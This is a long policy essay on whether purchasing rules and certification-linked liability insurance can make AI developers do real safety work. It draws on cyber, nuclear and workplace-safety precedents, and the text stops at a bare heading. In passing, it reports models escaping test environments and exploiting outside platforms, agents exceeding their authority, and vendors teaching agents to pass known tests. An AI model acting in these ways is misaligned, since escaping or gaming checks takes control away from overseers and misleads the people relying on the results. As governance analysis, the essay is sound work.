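If the buyer treats certified sellers alike whether or not they did the safety work, the company buys the certificate and skips the work. Its managers may sincerely believe that the certificate is enough. A competitor that spent the extra $5 million on the work would either lose money or charge more and lose the bid.

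Now suppose the buyer runs its own test of the agent before paying anything, and rejects the agent if the work is missing. The company would now lose money by getting the certificate without doing the work. But it would still lose more by doing the work, so it doesn't bid. Retesting protects this buyer from a bad product but doesn't make the company any safer. A larger fine for failing the test wouldn't help either, because the company can avoid it by not bidding.

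The buyer may still find a good supplier. A competitor that did the $5 million of work years ago, for its own reasons, only has to pay for the certificate and will pass the retest. The buyer then gets a safer agent, but through a selection effect, because certification didn't prompt the competitor's work.

The buyer would have to pay at least $2.2 million more to make the work worth doing for this contract alone. Alternatively, several buyers could impose the same requirement, letting the company spread the cost. If the company does the work once and buys one certificate for all the buyers, the choice changes as follows.

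| Buyers with the same requirement | Earnings if the seller does the work | How often the retest must expose missing work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.2 million loss | No rate is high enough |
| 2 | $0.8 million | More than 83% of the time |
| 5 | $9.8 million | More than 33% of the time |
| 10 | $24.8 million | More than 17% of the time |

With ten buyers, even a fairly poor test is enough, because a seller that skips the work risks $30 million of business to save $5 million. But if each buyer waits until halfway through the contract to run the test, a failure costs the seller only half of its earnings. With five buyers, the test would then have to catch missing work more than two-thirds of the time, and with two buyers no test would be good enough.

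Wrongly failing careful sellers also weakens the incentive. If the test failed one in five of them, the expected earnings from doing the safety work for two buyers would fall from $0.8 million to a loss of $0.4 million. If sellers know the test questions, some will spend a little money on teaching the agent to pass instead of $5 million on making it safer. The federal rule that vendors should not see the agency's test data is a sensible way to prevent this.

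### What security schemes have achieved

Governments have required cybersecurity certification for some contracts for years, and their experience offers some evidence. Britain launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 and soon required it for certain central government contracts, including some that involve personal data. It covers five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, login controls and malware defences. To get the basic certificate, a firm answers a questionnaire, which a certification body reviews. Cyber Essentials Plus also requires an assessor to test the firm's computers.

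British officials often say that organisations with the scheme's controls in place make 92 percent fewer insurance claims. The figure comes from claims data, not an experiment, and the officials who publicise it also promote the scheme.

Much of the difference could be a selection effect. A firm whose manager cares about software updates is probably more likely to seek the certificate, and less likely to be hacked with or without it. The insurance may also differ, because small British organisations that certify their whole business can get some cyber cover included. If the comparison mixed those policies with ones that other firms chose and paid for, certified firms that forgot they were insured would not claim, and so would look safer than they were.

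Suppose uncertified firms make 100 claims for every 10,000 policies and certified firms make 8, which is 92 percent fewer. If the certified firms would have made 20 without the scheme, it prevented 12 claims, and the remaining 80 claims in the difference would not have happened even without it. That would still be a 60 percent reduction, which is excellent for a cheap certificate. But a buyer who sees only the 92 percent figure can't tell whether the true effect is 60 percent, 90 percent or close to nothing.

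The scheme probably has some real effect, because it requires specific actions against common attacks, such as installing important security updates within 14 days, and experts broadly agree that these actions work. A firm that takes them has removed a hazard, whereas a management-system certificate can't show that a firm has done so. There is no comparable list of easy fixes for the worst risks of frontier AI.

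The US Defense Department found that sellers' own statements can be unreliable. From the end of 2017, contractors that handled certain sensitive information had to meet 110 security requirements, but they mostly attested to their own compliance. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that contractors were not applying the required controls consistently and that some lacked basic protections such as strong passwords.

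A later case shows that a self-assessment can be very inaccurate. In 2021 the contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 for the 110 requirements, on a scale that runs from minus 203 to 110. The following year an outside consultant told it that the true score was minus 142. According to the Justice Department, the company didn't correct its score until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. It paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the matter.

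The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it began writing into contracts in November 2025. Contractors with less sensitive information still assess themselves. Many of those with more sensitive information must be assessed by an accredited outside assessor every three years, and government assessors examine a small group with the most sensitive work. The department planned to begin the main phase of outside assessments on 10 November 2026.

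CMMC is therefore too new to show whether outside assessment reduces theft, but its history is strong evidence that a buyer who accepts a seller's word will sometimes pay for protection that does not exist. California's March order would also rely on sellers' word unless the departments add a check. If breaches become less common under CMMC, researchers will have to account for the small contractors with weak security that may have left defence work instead of paying for an assessment. Their departure would make the remaining suppliers look better without improving anyone's security.

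### How much a frontier developer would lose

A $3 million contract matters a great deal to a startup that builds agents on another company's model, but much less to the model's developer. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If the department had spent the full $200 million in a single year, it would have been about 1.5 percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion. That is half the maximum fine that the EU's AI Act sets for providers of general-purpose models. OpenAI has grown quickly since, so the same sum would now be a smaller share of its revenue.

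Government work also brings prestige, and losing it could worry other customers, so 1.5 percent may understate the pressure. Large companies could apply more pressure if they agreed on a common requirement, since together they buy far more than one department does. But most companies care more about leaks and wrong answers than about catastrophes that would mainly hurt other people.

In 2026 the Defense Department used its buying power to demand fewer restrictions on its use of AI. Anthropic had supplied AI for the department's classified systems. The company said the government could not use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the department ended the contract, according to The Indian Express' *What to Know About California’s Executive Order on AI*. The department also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which can make a supplier lose business with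 other defence contractors, and a legal fight followed.

California responded to such designations in its March order. The state's chief information security officer must review any new ones, and if the officer finds one improper, state agencies will get guidance on how to keep buying from the company. A buyer with different priorities can thus reduce the business a company loses when it is designated.

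Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) points out that the GSA's first draft clause, issued in March, would have overridden a seller's terms of service, even terms the government had previously accepted. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that the draft followed the government's "very public breakup" with Anthropic. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the breakup and the draft were connected.

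A defence official could reasonably argue that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how a country defends itself, and that an army can't depend on a tool that its maker may forbid it to use. The developer could reasonably answer that it knows best where its model is unreliable, and that nobody has to sell a product for every lawful purpose. A safety certificate might depend on the same restrictions that a powerful buyer wants to remove. The developer could then lose the contract or the certificate, or it could build a military version outside the certificate's scope. The federal purchasing memo would not cover that version if it were part of a national security system.

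### Models that nobody buys

A purchasing rule normally covers only what the buyer receives, so a developer could hold a valid certificate for its benefits agent while its researchers used a far more capable, unreleased model to write software for the next model. The GSA's draft clause would apply far up the supply chain, but its coverage depends on where the government's data goes, and an internal model may never handle any of that data.

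This gap matters because much of the danger in 2026 arose inside AI developers. The governor's office said California's November proposals followed dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A contract for a finished product would not have covered those tests.

A buyer could demand a certificate whose scope includes the developer's internal research and testing. The federal government might get one if it acted as a single customer. A benefits agency buying alone probably would not, and it would struggle to justify rejecting the cheapest suitable agent because of the developer's unrelated research. The developer might also decline to bid.

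California's proposals would instead regulate internal models by law. They would require independent verification during training and development as well as after release. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. In Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), the auditing nonprofit AVERI also supports counting a company that spends heavily on AI research as a large frontier developer, whatever its revenue. Without that change, a company that kept its best model to itself could avoid both a revenue threshold and every purchasing rule, because it would have no customers.

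## Making insurance depend on certification

Unlike most business customers, a liability insurer has to care about accidents that mainly hurt outsiders, because it pays when its client owes them compensation. It will lose money if it gives a discount for a worthless safety certificate.

Supporters of this use of insurance often cite the fire insurers of eighteenth-century Philadelphia, which charged less for safer buildings. Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that insurance could do the same for AI. Dattani and Kvist co-founded AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 standard, and Trout works there.

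### From a test to a premium

Suppose the company with the telephone agent for rental flats wants liability insurance. A tester attacks the agent and records how often it leaks personal data. The insurer estimates the risk from these results, the number of calls and the cost of past lawsuits, then sets a premium and conditions. The company might have to keep its certificate valid, retest the agent after every change of model and report every leak. The company makes the agent safer to get a lower premium or keep its cover. The insurer learns from the claims of this and other clients which failures cost the most, and the standards body adds tests for them.

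Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else will pay for its mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness it encourages. An insurer can monitor the client, make it pay the first part of any loss, or refuse a claim if the client broke the terms of the policy.

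A simple formula for the price is:

premium = (1 + loading) × probability of loss × insured loss

If a company has a 2 percent chance each year of a $5 million loss, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. With a 30 percent loading to cover the insurer's costs and profit, the premium is $130,000. A certificate that halves the probability of the loss would halve the premium, saving the company $65,000 a year. That would not pay for the $200,000 certificate in the purchasing example, but it would offset part of the cost for a company that also needs the certificate to win customers.

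The insurer will only give the discount if it believes certification reduces claims, and claims data take a long time to show that. Suppose certification cuts the share of companies that make a claim each year from 2 percent to 1 percent. With 100 certified and 100 uncertified companies, the insurer would expect one claim a year from the certified companies and two from the others, a difference that could easily be chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the reduction, it would need about 2,300 policies of each kind for a year. AIUC may revise its standard every quarter, so by the time the insurer had enough data, they could cover several versions of the certificate.

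The formula also rewards anything that makes a payout less likely, whether or not it prevents an accident. If a certificate helps companies win lawsuits, the insurer can offer a discount even if just as many people get hurt. Under a pilot scheme in Connecticut, certification by an approved verifier would help a company in court without fully protecting it, according to LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

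### A $100 billion accident and a $1 billion policy

The formula works much less well for catastrophes. Suppose a frontier developer has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm, and its policy pays at most $1 billion. The premium is 1.3 × 0.001 × $1 billion, or $1.3 million, while the expected harm is $100 million a year. An AIUC report also put the direct damage from an AI catastrophe at around $100 billion and warned that the wider economic damage could reach trillions, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*.

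If the developer has $20 billion in assets and the courts make it pay all it can, the costs fall as follows.

| Who pays | Share of the $100 billion | Expected cost per year | Yearly benefit of halving the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $1 billion | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| Developer | $20 billion | $20 million | $10 million |
| Victims and taxpayers | $79 billion | $79 million | $39.5 million |

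A safety measure that halved the probability would be worth $50 million a year to society, but it would cut the premium by only $650,000. Because the measure would also protect the developer's own assets, the developer might spend up to about $10.7 million a year on it. If the measure cost $20 million, the developer would have no financial reason to adopt it, even though the benefit to society would exceed the cost. Limited liability also prevents shareholders from losing more than they invested, however large the remaining bill.

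An insurer may give no discount for a measure that makes an accident less severe. For example, if an emergency shut-off reduced the damage from $100 billion to $10 billion, the insurer would still pay its full $1 billion limit.

A real premium would probably be much higher than $1.3 million, because the insurer must be able to pay $1 billion at any time. If it held an extra $500 million for this policy and its investors wanted a return of 8 percent, the reserve alone would cost $40 million a year. The insurer would still need most of that reserve to cover a safer developer, so the discount for safety would be a small part of the premium.

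Trout argues that a cap on cover need not do much harm if it is high enough, because beyond some point larger losses probably don't lead to more safety work. That may be true of a $50 billion cap, but the insurer in the example, with an expected payout of $1 million a year, could justify hiring only a few safety engineers.

Courts may also make a developer pay much less than it could afford. In the United States, AI developers are generally liable only if they failed to take well-established precautions that victims can prove would have prevented the harm, according to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*. There may be no well-established precautions against a new kind of accident. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) favours stronger liability because liability grows with the risk and leaves companies to find the cheapest way to reduce that risk. Eastland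 (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration has also embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Stronger liability would make insurers charge more for the harm they cover, but it can't make a bankrupt company pay.

### What insurers sold and excluded in 2026

In February 2026, AIUC and ElevenLabs announced what they called the first insurance policy for an AI agent. It covers financial loss from invented answers and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). ElevenLabs says its AIUC-1 tests gave insurers the risk data they needed, but it doesn't name the insurer or state the maximum payout in its announcement.

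Other policies have limits below the sums at stake in some AI lawsuits. Testudo, a British AI insurance company, offers up to $9.25 million per client, according to Atrium, one of the insurers backing it. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that an American solar company is seeking more than $110 million from Google over a lawsuit that an AI search summary allegedly invented. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, according to S&P Global.

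Testudo's chief executive told the Wall Street Journal that the largest AI companies would happily buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to insure a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

The broker Aon says more than 90 percent of insured AI risk is under "silent" cover, meaning ordinary policies that neither include nor exclude it, the Hindustan Times reports. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, extra clauses and types of exclusion. They found that insurers expressly covered some threats, excluded others and did not address others, while a fourth group did not fit conventional private insurance.

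Silent cover gives a company no reason to get certified, because an insurer that never asked about AI charges careless and careful companies the same premium. Silent cover can also end suddenly. Before the attacks of September 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in business policies at no extra cost. After insured losses of $32.5 billion, they quickly excluded it or charged much more, and the price of each dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold, according to Trout.

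Insurers have begun to do the same with AI, before any comparable disaster. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, published optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. A narrower one removes only defamation and similar harms. The insurers AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American also asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions.

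Marsh, the largest insurance broker, warned insurers that AI exclusions would be a "backward step" and lead to more disputes. It said it would advise clients to buy elsewhere. But exclusions create a need for separate AI cover, and insurers selling it can ask for a certificate. Clients first have to notice that their old policies no longer cover AI, and most have not checked, according to Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*.

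Some of the new policies already come with conditions. AI Central reports that the insurer QBE covers fines under the EU's AI Act if the client can show that it follows the Act's governance rules. From January 2027, Cowbell will insure small American businesses against AI agents that exceed their authority or leak data, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

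Insurers worry most about many clients making claims at once. Suppose an insurer collects $130 million a year in premiums from 1,000 companies, each with a 2 percent annual chance of a $5 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 20 claims a year, costing $100 million, and will rarely see more than 30. Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same model, and the only risk is a flaw that has a 2 percent chance each year of causing every agent to fail. The expected loss is still $100 million a year, so a premium based on expected loss would be the same. But in a year when the agents fail, the insurer owes $5 billion, or about 38 years of premiums.

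Kevin Kalinich, an executive at Aon, has said that insurers could bear a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a failure that triggers thousands of claims at once. Certification may do little to reduce this risk, because if 1,000 agents all passed the same tests, the tests may have missed the same flaw in each of them.

### Who pays when a certified agent fails

AIUC wrote AIUC-1, runs the tests, issues the certificates (according to Schellman) and sells insurance to companies that pass. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* cites security researcher Zack Korman, who argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. If AIUC tests strictly, it could lose both a certification client and an insurance client. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies gave inflated ratings to companies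 that paid them.

AIUC's founders reply that bad certificates would cost them money, because their insurance business would suffer if certified agents caused losses. This is a better safeguard than most certifiers have, since an ordinary certifier pays nothing when a client has an accident. Its strength depends on how much of the loss AIUC would bear.

AIUC probably bears little of the cost of claims directly. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) cites media reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It designs the policies, assesses the risk and sets the price, while a licensed partner issues the policies and pays the claims. Mindgard, a security company that sells tests for AI agents, names Beazley as one such partner. AIUC earns a commission and perhaps a bonus if claims are low. Mindgard's account is second-hand, but The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025) also reported that large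 insurance companies provide the policies.

Suppose AIUC sells 100 policies at $130,000 each and earns a 20 percent commission. (AIUC's real terms may differ.) The partner collects $13 million, pays AIUC $2.6 million and expects $10 million in claims, which leaves $400,000. AIUC gets a fifth of that as a bonus.

| | Claims as expected | Claims twice as high |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC's commission | $2.6 million | $2.6 million |
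| AIUC's bonus | $80,000 | 0 |
| Partner's result after paying AIUC | $320,000 gain | $9.6 million loss |

In the bad year the partner does almost $10 million worse, while AIUC does $80,000 worse. But the partner could refuse to renew, and AIUC would then lose $2.6 million a year and much of its reputation. The founders' reply is therefore reasonable, but it assumes the partner would notice bad certificates and could take its business elsewhere. A partner that examines the test results itself would be a much better check on AIUC than the bonus.

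This check also works only for harm that the policy covers. AIUC-1 includes requirements against catastrophic misuse, but a policy for invented answers and data leaks would pay nothing if someone used the agent to attack a power grid. The insurer also pays nothing if an agent fails at a company that got the certificate without buying the insurance. AIUC risks its reputation in both cases, but no claim payout would reduce its insurance income.

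### What cyber insurers changed

American officials once had similar hopes for cyber insurance. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the market, expecting insurers to reward good security with lower premiums. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that the market grew but did little for security. Insurers sent clients long questionnaires and seldom tested the answers. A company could truthfully say that it used multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts.

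Most insurers based their prices on a client's revenue and industry, so a client that improved its security still paid the same premium. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 then surprised insurers. The Washington research institute FDD (2026) concluded in a public comment that cyber insurance was not improving security behaviour.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do the same, because insurers will have little data on past losses, models are even harder to assess than computer networks, and an insurer that pays for thorough checks may lose customers to a cheaper one. AIUC's tests address part of this argument, because attacking a live agent reveals more than a questionnaire does. They address less of it for frontier developers, whose worst risks are much harder to test.

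Trout (2026) replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan clients' systems continuously, and they agree on requiring multi-factor authentication and software that monitors each computer for signs of attack. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits insurers' worries with making multi-factor authentication standard.

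Insurers probably made some firms adopt it, since a client that refuses can lose its cover. But a firm might also have adopted it because of new laws, customer demands or fear of an attack. Researchers could separate these causes by comparing similar firms whose insurers introduced the rule at different times. Differences between insured and uninsured firms could reflect a selection effect, like the Cyber Essentials claims figures.

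Trout also points out that cyber insurers have usually made money. In 2017 they paid out 32.4 percent of premiums in claims, even though the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion. This shows that they can price the risk of a large group, but an insurer can do that profitably without its clients becoming any more careful.

Trout argues that even crudely priced insurance helps, because a premium based on size makes expanding more expensive. If a developer doubles the number of agents it runs and its premium doubles too, it has a reason to grow more slowly. But the premium gives the developer no reason to make each agent safer, so it works like a tax on using AI.

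Insurers can also reduce their losses by hiding evidence. Trout reports that after some cyberattacks, insurers provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client, because the findings might help someone sue. The client then could not learn from the attack. Insurance could lead companies to hide evidence too. According to the Hindustan Times, venture capitalist David Sacks, who serves on a White House AI task force, said an insurer could sometimes use a safety problem reported inside a company to deny its executives cover against personal lawsuits. That might make executives fix problems faster, or discourage staff from writing problems down.

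Law was responsible for much of what cyber insurance did achieve. In 2002 California passed the first American law that required companies to tell people when someone had stolen their data. Victims began to sue, and companies bought insurance to pay the legal costs. According to Trout, disclosure rules also made it harder to hide bad incidents, so insurers and their clients put more effort into preventing harm. AI insurers would probably need similar rules on reporting incidents before their claims data could improve a safety standard.

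### Nuclear insurers and peer inspection

Nuclear power is the most encouraging precedent. Utilities were reluctant to build plants without affordable insurance, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. The act required operators to carry insurance, made clear who was liable for an accident and provided government money for losses above what that insurance covered. Insurers formed a pool, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), to share the risk.

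ANI inspects plants and can add a surcharge to the premiums of those it considers less safe. According to Trout, its ratings partly agree with the federal regulator's reports and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). This suggests ANI can tell safer plants from less safe ones, which cyber insurers struggled to do with their clients. Operators also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers damage to their own plants and has linked its premiums to INPO's ratings.

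| Body | How it checks a plant | What it can do about poor safety |
|---|---|---|
| Federal regulator | Licensing and government inspections | Fine the operator or shut the plant |
| INPO | Visits by experienced staff from the industry | Give a low rating, which other operators see |
| ANI | Its own inspections | Charge a higher premium |
| NEIL | Its own inspections and INPO's ratings | Charge a higher premium or limit cover |

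Serious safety incidents at American plants have fallen by more than a factor of ten, which Trout attributes "in no small part" to insurers. Insurers may well deserve some credit, but it is hard to say how much, because operators answered to all these bodies during much of the same period. The law also required operators to carry insurance, so there are no uninsured plants to compare. And the regulator could close a plant, which is a much stronger threat than a surcharge. A better test would be to compare plants that the regulator treated the same but that paid different surcharges, and see which improved faster.

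There is better evidence that nuclear insurers understood the risk. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they expected one serious accident in about 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). A 1975 government report had estimated one in 20,000. For 100 reactors, the insurers' figure means an accident every four years, and the government's means one every 200 years. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure closer to the truth.

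The comparison may make the insurers look somewhat more accurate than they were. A premium includes a loading on top of the estimated risk, so it can look like a more pessimistic forecast than the insurer made unless the analyst removes the loading. The 1981 study also came two years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, though Trout dates the insurers' accuracy to the 1970s. Even so, an ordinary loading is too small to explain a fiftyfold gap.

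AI insurers would have a harder job than nuclear insurers. An inspector can return to the same slowly changing reactor for decades, whereas a developer may replace its model within months. Even nuclear insurers limit what they risk, and ANI's maximum cover, adjusted for inflation, is not much higher than in 1957.

### Compulsory cover and public backstops

Trout's preferred policy for AI borrows heavily from nuclear power. The government would require a few large developers to carry a lot of cover for specific catastrophic risks. It would not accept cover from a "pure captive", an insurer that the developer owns, because the developer would then be insuring itself. Ideally, the developers would set up a mutual insurer. Each would help pay for the others' accidents, and so would have a reason to check how careful the others were.

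If the policy in the earlier example paid $20 billion instead of $1 billion, the premium would be at least $26 million, and halving the probability of a payout would save $13 million a year, making good safety work much more rewarding. But rivals who inspect each other might learn trade secrets or agree to go easy on one another. Trout's alternative is an insurance pool that the government more or less forces insurers to form. He expects this pool to charge developers more and have a more hostile relationship with them.

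LawAI proposes compulsory liability insurance as an alternative to having developers choose and pay their own verifiers. A developer would still choose and pay its insurer, but an insurer that was too lenient would lose its own money. AIUC's arrangement shows that the law would need to make whoever assesses the developer bear a real share of the loss.

In an earlier proposal, Trout (2024) would have the state act as insurer of last resort and charge developers a fee for each large training run. If a run of 10²⁶ operations had a 0.1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in harm, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $100 million. Renting the chips for the run would cost about $139 million at the price used earlier, so the fee would add more than 70 percent to that cost. Trout recommends basing the fee on computing power, which is easy to measure. But a careful developer would then pay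 the same as a careless one unless the government also gave a discount for safety.

Allen (2026) instead wants insurance to speed up the use of AI. His paper, *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes four measures to build an AI insurance market, including licensed verifiers and a phased government backstop modeled on the Price-Anderson Act. Verifiers would give insurers the independent checks that the cyber insurance market lacked. But total harm could still rise if cheaper insurance led companies to use AI much more.

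A backstop can also encourage carelessness if the government covers large losses for free. FDD's plan for public cyber reinsurance counters this by making insurers pay the first part of a loss and a share of the rest. It also caps the total liability and recovers money later to protect taxpayers. If an AI scheme used the same design, insurers might pay the first $1 billion of the $100 billion accident and 20 percent of the next $49 billion. Insurers would then pay $10.8 billion in total and the government $39.2 billion. With a 30 percent loading, halving the probability would save the developer about $7 million in premiums, instead of $650,000.

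The government could charge for its part too. Its expected cost would be $39.2 million a year, so it could offer a discount of $19.6 million to a developer that truly halved the risk, more than the private insurers could offer. But a public agency would then have to decide which certificates deserve the discount, with even less data on catastrophes than insurers have on leaks. It could start by running detailed disaster scenarios, as the federal terrorism insurance programme does and as AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes for AI. Scenarios can reveal losses that nobody had thought to insure, though they can't show how likely those losses are.

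GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer AI policies worth billions of dollars by 2030, but only if the whole industry coordinates. Even then, a $5 billion policy would cover only a twentieth of the cost of the accident in the example.

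## Whether certification has reduced harm in other industries

An insurer that gives a discount for a certificate expects certified clients to cause less harm. AI insurers don't yet have enough claims to know whether they do, but researchers have had decades to study two older programmes. OHSAS 18001 is an international standard for managing workplace safety, and Responsible Care is the chemical industry's programme for safety and the environment. The best American study of OHSAS 18001 found that it prevented a fifth of injuries and illnesses, while a large Danish study found no effect. Responsible Care seems to have achieved little, even after its members had to get outside certification.

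### Separating selection from treatment

Suppose researchers follow a group of plants that get a safety certificate and a matched group that don't. They measure average injuries per plant in the year before certification and again three years after it.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified plants | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Matched uncertified plants | 5 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| Gap | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

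In the later year, certified plants had 1.5 fewer injuries than uncertified plants. They already had 1 fewer before certification, which is the selection effect. The remaining 0.5 is the treatment effect. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. A buyer who looks only at the later year may credit the certificate with the full 1.5.

It implies that the certified plants would have had 3.5 injuries without the certificate, so certification prevented one in seven injuries. Under the alternative assumption that both groups would have improved by the same percentage, the certified plants would have fallen to 3.6, and certification prevented one in six.

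The inference also assumes that, without the certificate, the certified plants would have improved as much as the others did. This assumption fails if a new manager buys guards for the machines and applies for a certificate in the same year, because the injuries prevented by the guards would be attributed to certification. It also fails if a plant seeks a certificate after an unusually bad year and would have returned to normal anyway.

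Researchers must measure the baseline before certification has any influence on a plant. If the plant fixes its worst hazards while preparing for the audit and researchers take the baseline after that, they will wrongly attribute part of certification's effect to safer plants being more likely to seek certification.

Both groups also have to keep counting injuries in the same way. If a plant has 5 injuries a year and records 4, then has 4 after certification and records them all, its records show no improvement. A manager afraid of losing the certificate might do the opposite and leave a sprained wrist out of the log.

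Comparing certified plants with uncertified ones assumes that certification does not affect the uncertified plants. If they copy their certified neighbours, the comparison understates the benefit of certification.

### Four studies of OHSAS 18001

The British standards body BSI published OHSAS 18001 in 1999, after certifiers from 15 countries worked on it. Like other management-system standards, it sets no limit on harm. It later became the basis for ISO 45001.

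*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) uses records of American workplaces from 1995 to 2016. It combines confidential data from some of the world's largest certifiers on who held certificates with injury figures that the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics collects from individual workplaces. Ten certifiers supplied just over 1,300 certificates, according to LRQA's *ISO 45001* (2022), a certifier's interview with the chair of ISO's committee on workplace safety. BSI puts the number of certified sites in the research at roughly 300, perhaps because the federal survey reaches only a sample of workplaces each year.

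Viswanathan and colleagues found that workplaces that sought certificates already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. They also found that certification itself reduced the total number of cases by 20 percent, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24 percent. An earlier version of the study also suggested a reduction in the most severe cases, but LRQA's interviewee called that estimate "rather imprecise".

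This is the best evidence that a management-system certificate can reduce harm. The law requires employers to answer the survey, so the results don't depend on what managers think of their own certificates. The main doubt is that certified firms may also have changed in ways the data don't show, such as hiring a new manager, and those changes could explain the reduction in harm.

Certifiers have publicised the result with less caution. BSI claims that the research conclusively proves the benefit of such a standard, which no study of this kind can do. Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health safety management systems make safer workplace* presents the findings as proof that certified firms deserve their better image. LRQA's interviewee was more careful, pointing out that the findings came from one country and that two Spanish studies had found worse accident records among firms seeking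 certificates.

A large Spanish study is much less encouraging. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a government survey of 5,147 firms, 1,898 of them certified. Interviewers asked managers about accidents in the previous two years and checked the answers against other records where possible.

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Uncertified firms |
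|---|---|---|
| Minor, with time off work | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

The difference in minor accidents was small but statistically significant once the researchers allowed for each firm's sector and size. The difference in serious accidents could have been due to chance. The rate of fatal accidents was almost 13 times as high in certified firms, but this may reflect very few deaths. Each figure is an average of the firms' own rates, so a firm with five employees counts as much as one with 5,000. One death in a five-person firm is a rate of 200 per 1,000 employees, and six such deaths would produce the entire fatal accident rate for certified firms.

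The survey also took place only once, so it can't show whether the certified firms were getting safer or more dangerous, or whether their accidents came before or after certification.

*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) used national registers to compare 805 Danish workplaces that adopted certified safety systems between 2010 and 2018 with 12,297 matched workplaces that did not. Two years before certification, the adopters' risk of severe accidents was already 14 percent lower than the others'. Three years after certification, it was 15 percent lower, so almost the whole gap existed before certification. The researchers also found no reduction in reportable accidents overall.

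*A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001 on the occupational injury rate in Iran* (Ghahramani and Summala, 2017) compared three certified and three uncertified manufacturers over 11 years and found no overall effect. One certified company's injury rate fell from 20.3 per 100 employees in 1999 to 3.0 in 2009, but it had already fallen to 9.4 by 2002, the year the company was certified. The rates at the other two certified companies hardly changed.

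Six companies are too few to show whether certification reduces injuries. A company that averages nine injuries a year will often have six or twelve in a given year by chance, so a real reduction of 20 percent would be easy to miss. Ghahramani and Summala also suspected that some departments did not report every injury, perhaps deliberately after certification.

| Country | Comparison | Were certified firms already safer? | Change after certification |
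|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Matched workplaces, before and after | Yes | 20% fewer injuries and illnesses |
| Spain | 1,898 certified and 3,249 uncertified firms, surveyed once | Unknown, but riskier sectors had more certificates | Not measured |
| Denmark | 805 certified and 12,297 matched workplaces, before and after | Yes | No detectable effect |
| Iran | Three certified and three uncertified companies, before and after | Mixed | One company improved, no overall effect |

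### Why the results differ

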